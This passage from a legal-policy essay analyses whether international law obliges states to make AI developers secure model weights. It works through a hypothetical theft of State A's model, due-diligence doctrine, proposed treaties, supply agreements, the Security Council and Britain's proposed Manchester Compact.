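### Four objections

State A would first argue that criminals stole the model and that it did not help them. This is a poor defence on its own, because a state is responsible for its own failure even when someone else does the harm. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect the US embassy in Tehran from militants, before it considered Iran's later approval of their actions.

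A has a better argument based on the gang's location. In *Corfu Channel*, the mines lay in Albanian waters and struck ships there, whereas the gang attacked B's hospitals from a third country. The theft took place on A's territory, but the victim was A's own company. The *Corfu Channel* rule fits much better if the gang runs the stolen model on servers in A and A knows about it.

To get round this, B could argue that building the model was itself a dangerous activity, like running a chemical plant, and that A had to keep it from harming its neighbours. A would answer that the harm is too indirect. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover only activities that risk causing such harm through their "physical consequences". A stolen model causes harm only after someone gives it a task, unlike cadmium, which flows downstream regardless of anyone's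 intentions.

A poorly secured AI system is more like a badly guarded store of explosives than a chemical plant, because theft can make both dangerous. But this comparison weakens B's case, because governments wrote the nuclear security convention and resolution 1540 to deal with similar dangers. They would have had less reason to do so if they had thought custom already required adequate security.

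The third objection is that the rulings on current standards concern the environment. Due diligence also applies in other fields, as in the Srebrenica case, but B would be asking a court to combine a duty from those other cases with a method from the environmental ones.

The last and most serious objection is that states disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts by computer, but listed this as a voluntary norm. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have since said that a legal duty exists. Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet establish a specific customary rule, and Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts.

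Even lawyers who accept a duty of due diligence tend to read it narrowly. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law by an international group of experts, includes due diligence among its rules. It says that a state must act to end a harmful operation it knows about, but it rejects a general duty to take preventive measures, which would include requiring developers to adopt a security standard.

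B would probably lose, even though A was careless. B can prove that A knew about the flaw and had a remedy, and version 2 would be useful evidence of both, but it can't show with any confidence that existing customary international law obliges a state to make its companies guard their models. A court could draw on the 2025 opinion to extend the duty that far, but it would have to take several new steps in one case.

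B would have a stronger case if A had known in March that a gang had the model and said nothing until B's hospitals failed in May. B could then rely on the part of the 1949 judgment that is hardest to dispute, which held Albania responsible for failing to warn approaching ships. The location of the attack would still be a problem, but judges might extend a duty to warn more readily than a duty to secure an industry, because warning is much less burdensome for a state.

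### Could custom grow?

If existing customary international law doesn't cover the theft, states could in time create a customary rule that does, though laws that governments pass purely to protect themselves would not count towards it.

Evidence of state practice would also be scarce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security instruments because many are unpublished, so nobody can tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. Rules on protecting the most capable models are likely to be unpublished too. Unpublished practice does little to build customary law, because other states can't react to it.

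If twenty governments published laws requiring version 2, B could argue that the practice was widespread among the states concerned, but the encryption method might change again before that practice had been documented. Customary international law is therefore poorly suited to making a particular version binding. It could support a lasting general duty to protect dangerous models, with the current standard as evidence of what that duty requires.

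### What the other routes need

The table compares all six routes. The times are rough estimates, based where possible on precedents such as the port security code and the nuclear security amendment.

| Route | What it needs | How fast it could work | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty with a reference clause | Negotiation and ratification | Two years to more than ten | States that join |
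| Standing body with tacit acceptance | A founding treaty | Years to set up, then roughly 3 to 18 months for each new version | Members that do not opt out |
| Supply agreement | A buyer that needs chips or models | Months | The buyer, towards the supplier |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Weeks after a disaster; otherwise perhaps never | Every UN member |
| Due diligence under existing custom | A court willing to extend the duty | At once, if the duty exists | Every state |
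| New custom | General practice that states accept as law | Probably many years | Every state except persistent objectors |

### A new treaty

A security treaty should be easier to agree on than one that limits AI itself, because a state that hosts a valuable model already wants to prevent its theft. But the most capable thieves work for governments. Each party would therefore be promising to defend its developers against the other parties' intelligence services, and probably none of those services would promise to stop trying to steal models.

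The published proposals cover security audits in more detail than the standard that auditors should use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would apply to models trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. Developers of models above the threshold would have to undergo "security and governance audits", which accredited private firms could carry out. States would enforce the treaty.

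That wording would not settle State A's case, because the proposal doesn't specify which version of the standard applies. An auditor could pass the developer for following version 1 or fail it for ignoring version 2. Scholefield and colleagues think standards work may have to happen outside the established bodies to save time. They report a suggestion by the researcher Kristina Fort that the safety institutes write the standards, since they could work faster than ISO's joint committee on AI, though other countries might consider them less legitimate.

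A framework convention would let states postpone choosing a standard. They would first agree on broad duties and an institution, then add detailed protocols, as they did with climate change. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, two scholars of AI governance, recommend listing the planned protocols at the outset, with timetables for negotiating them. If model weight security were on the list, governments could sign before a standard was finished, but they could also then never complete the protocol.

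*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) contains the fullest draft text. The draft would ban the largest training runs and place most AI chips under international monitoring. It has fifteen articles, according to the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. The agreement could not bind states outside it, but it would put pressure on them by requiring parties to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to stop superintelligence there.

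The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves much of the technical detail to annexes that governments would finish later. One of these annexes could include a standard for securing AI model weights. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

A state can also leave a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice of withdrawal from an agreement that caps computing power, because that is about how long the fastest builders have taken to put up a frontier data centre. Four months is rather short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. If the treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention generally rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. For a security standard, the drafters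 could set a notice period longer than four months, since a state gains little by leaving its own developers exposed.

### A standing body

Tacit acceptance would handle version 2 better than a fixed treaty text, but possibly not fast enough. If a new AI body had adopted version 2 in January under MARPOL's minimum timetable of 16 months, it would have taken effect in May of the following year, two months after the theft, so State A would not have been in breach. Under a timetable like ICAO's, version 2 could have applied by April of the year it was adopted, unless State A had notified a difference.

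The November 2025 text by Scher and colleagues would allow much faster changes. A technical body would propose changes to "technical definitions and safeguard protocols". The body's director-general could put some of them into effect immediately if waiting posed a security risk. These changes would last thirty days and then need the approval of an executive council. At first, the council would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

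This emergency power covers computing thresholds, the size of chip clusters and the limits on research. It does not mention security standards, but drafters could add them, and thirty-day rules would suit urgent software fixes. However, governments asked to enforce an immediate change would want a vote on the council, and most states would not have one.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would not need a treaty and would certify countries rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to put the international standards into its own law and be able to enforce them reliably. One version of those standards would require governments to license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. Regulators would require measures against "unauthorized copying of model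 weights and code", and firms would have to demonstrate their security to get a licence.

Countries with a certificate would refuse imports that involve AI from countries without one, and could stop selling them chips. Trager and colleagues would also let the organization make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

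If State A kept version 1, it could lose its certificate without anyone going to court. But its developer makes one of the best models in the world, and other countries might want the model more than A needs their certificate. Trager and colleagues admit the departure of a few large markets could weaken the scheme or end it. They hoped governments would agree on its structure within six months of a global summit, but by late 2026 no organization had been set up to run it.

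### Chips, models and supply conditions

A supply agreement can adapt the wording of nuclear supply agreements to incorporate the standard. A government that sells advanced chips could require the buyer's data centres to protect model weights at a level no lower than version 1 of the standard sets, with later versions applying once both sides accept them. A similar condition could apply when a developer wants to run its model in a foreign data centre, because the copies need as much protection as the original.

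In January 2025, the United States issued a rule that controlled exports of the most advanced closed model weights and attached security conditions to large chip shipments abroad. The Commerce Department abandoned it that May, just before most companies had to comply. A government acting alone can make and drop such a rule quickly, which is a reason to put the conditions in an agreement between states.

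In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which relays a Financial Times report. The group could build on this accord by adding security conditions to its members' trade in chips. This route is limited, however, because a pact that guards against China won't bind Chinese developers.

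Suppose A had bought its developer's chips under an agreement that required version 2. The supplier could refuse the next shipment. B would have no claim under the agreement because it is not a party to it. If A designed and made its own chips, no supplier could impose the condition.

### The Security Council

The Security Council can bind every state faster than any other body. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001, it adopted resolution 1373, which obliged all UN members to act against the financing of terrorism. It can also refer to outside standards. Resolution 2396 of 2017 requires states to develop the ability to use airline passenger data "in furtherance of" ICAO's standards and recommended practices. In 2005, by contrast, the council only "strongly urged" states to follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force.

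A binding resolution requires the Security Council to find a threat to the peace, and it needs nine votes and no veto. The United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, both have vetoes, so the council could act only on terms they accept. Neither is likely to accept a detailed standard written by the other. General wording is more plausible, such as the "appropriate effective" measures of resolution 1540. B would then have to argue about whether version 1 was still effective after researchers had broken it. That would be much easier than arguing under customary law, because A would clearly have a duty to protect the weights.

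If a stolen AI model caused a disaster, governments might become willing within days to accept a binding security standard. In a hurry, they would adopt whatever standard was ready, which is a good reason to finish one beforehand.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed the most prominent current agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027, and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

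- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI is a force for good, "kept out of the hands of bad actors"

The last of these comes closest to protecting weights, but it names no standard. The announcement does say that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will publish details of "new international standards for discussion" before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It doesn't specify the compact's legal form. The G20 cannot make law, so the compact will probably be non-binding unless members negotiate a treaty.

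Under a non-binding compact, State A would not be in breach for keeping version 1. If A had joined the compact, State B could still cite it as evidence that A knew the risk and had accepted a standard as good practice. The compact could also supply the text for a later treaty, as the IMO's voluntary guidelines on ballast water did.

According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain is putting this agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law of its own. This is understandable for a government that fears driving developers abroad, but it means Britain doesn't yet have a working law for other countries to copy. The nearest it has is a cyber security bill that would bring data centres under stricter rules.

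The two largest AI powers are also an obstacle to the compact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations and Chinese ambitions among the obstacles, along with pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. When the American and Chinese presidents met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed only to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents, as Mills reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). Incident notices would at least help State A give any warning it might owe State B.

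### Who has to accept the standard?

Most proposals for international rules on AI need the United States and China to take part. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would not be effective without both. If forty states without a frontier developer adopted version 2, they would do little to protect any frontier model.

But the hosts' agreement should not be enough to bind other states. The likely victims also have a special interest, as they do with oil spills, and a rule accepted only by hosts might suit developers and leave B badly protected.

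Drafters could copy the model of shipping treaties and require a minimum number of states, together holding a minimum share of the world's AI computing capacity, to join before the treaty takes effect. They would have to choose the share carefully, because a 50% threshold would let any country with more than half of that capacity block the treaty alone.

Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for whichever states currently have the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and other states would also have seats. This is better than a permanent veto for two countries because the reserved seats can change hands as the industry changes. The leading states might still not join. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others, whereas some might use an AI inspectorate to learn what a rival's best companies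 can do.

A smaller group of states could start without its rivals and admit others later. It would share information more readily and finish sooner, but the states outside would have less reason to regard its standard as theirs. B could hardly claim that the standard was generally accepted if half of the host states had never seen a draft.

### Checking security without exposing it

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Security is one of the harder areas to open to outside scrutiny, because a full account of a developer's defences would help an attacker.

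Certifying countries reduces this problem. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, each government inspects its own developers, and foreigners examine only that government's laws and its ability to enforce them. A state could even recommend a standard to others without explaining the technical reason for it, though they would be less likely to follow it. This arrangement shares a weakness with port security, where the government that approves a security plan also judges whether it works.

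Accredited private auditors could provide a second opinion. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that security audits need less sensitive information than tests of the models themselves. That may be true of an audit against a checklist, but an auditor assessing whether a foreign intelligence service could break in has to see the weak points, which makes the auditor a target too.

Inspectors can also examine material on site without taking it away. The November 2025 draft would let international staff read training code and data at the developer's site, under supervision and with a log of what they opened, but would forbid them to remove storage devices. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar practice called managed access, under which the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. However, the November 2025 draft would also let the technical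 body ask for copies of a model during and after training. Each copy would be another target for theft, and the draft commits the body only to "maintain robust security practices". If a treaty binds states to a security standard, its inspectors should have to meet the same standard.

For most purposes, foreign governments need to know only which version of the standard A's law requires, when an independent auditor last checked the developer, and whether the developer passed. Even that can be unsafe to publish. If A publicly reported that its developers still used version 1, thieves would learn which encryption method to attack, so such notices should go to other governments in confidence, with a deadline for fixing the problem.

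After a theft, B would also need the logs that show how the gang got in. Only A and its developer hold them, and B can't prove without them that version 2 would have made a difference. A treaty could require A to give the logs to a small panel of cleared experts that both states trust, who would report the cause and keep the rest secret. If A refused, under the *Corfu Channel* judgment a court could draw inferences from other evidence.
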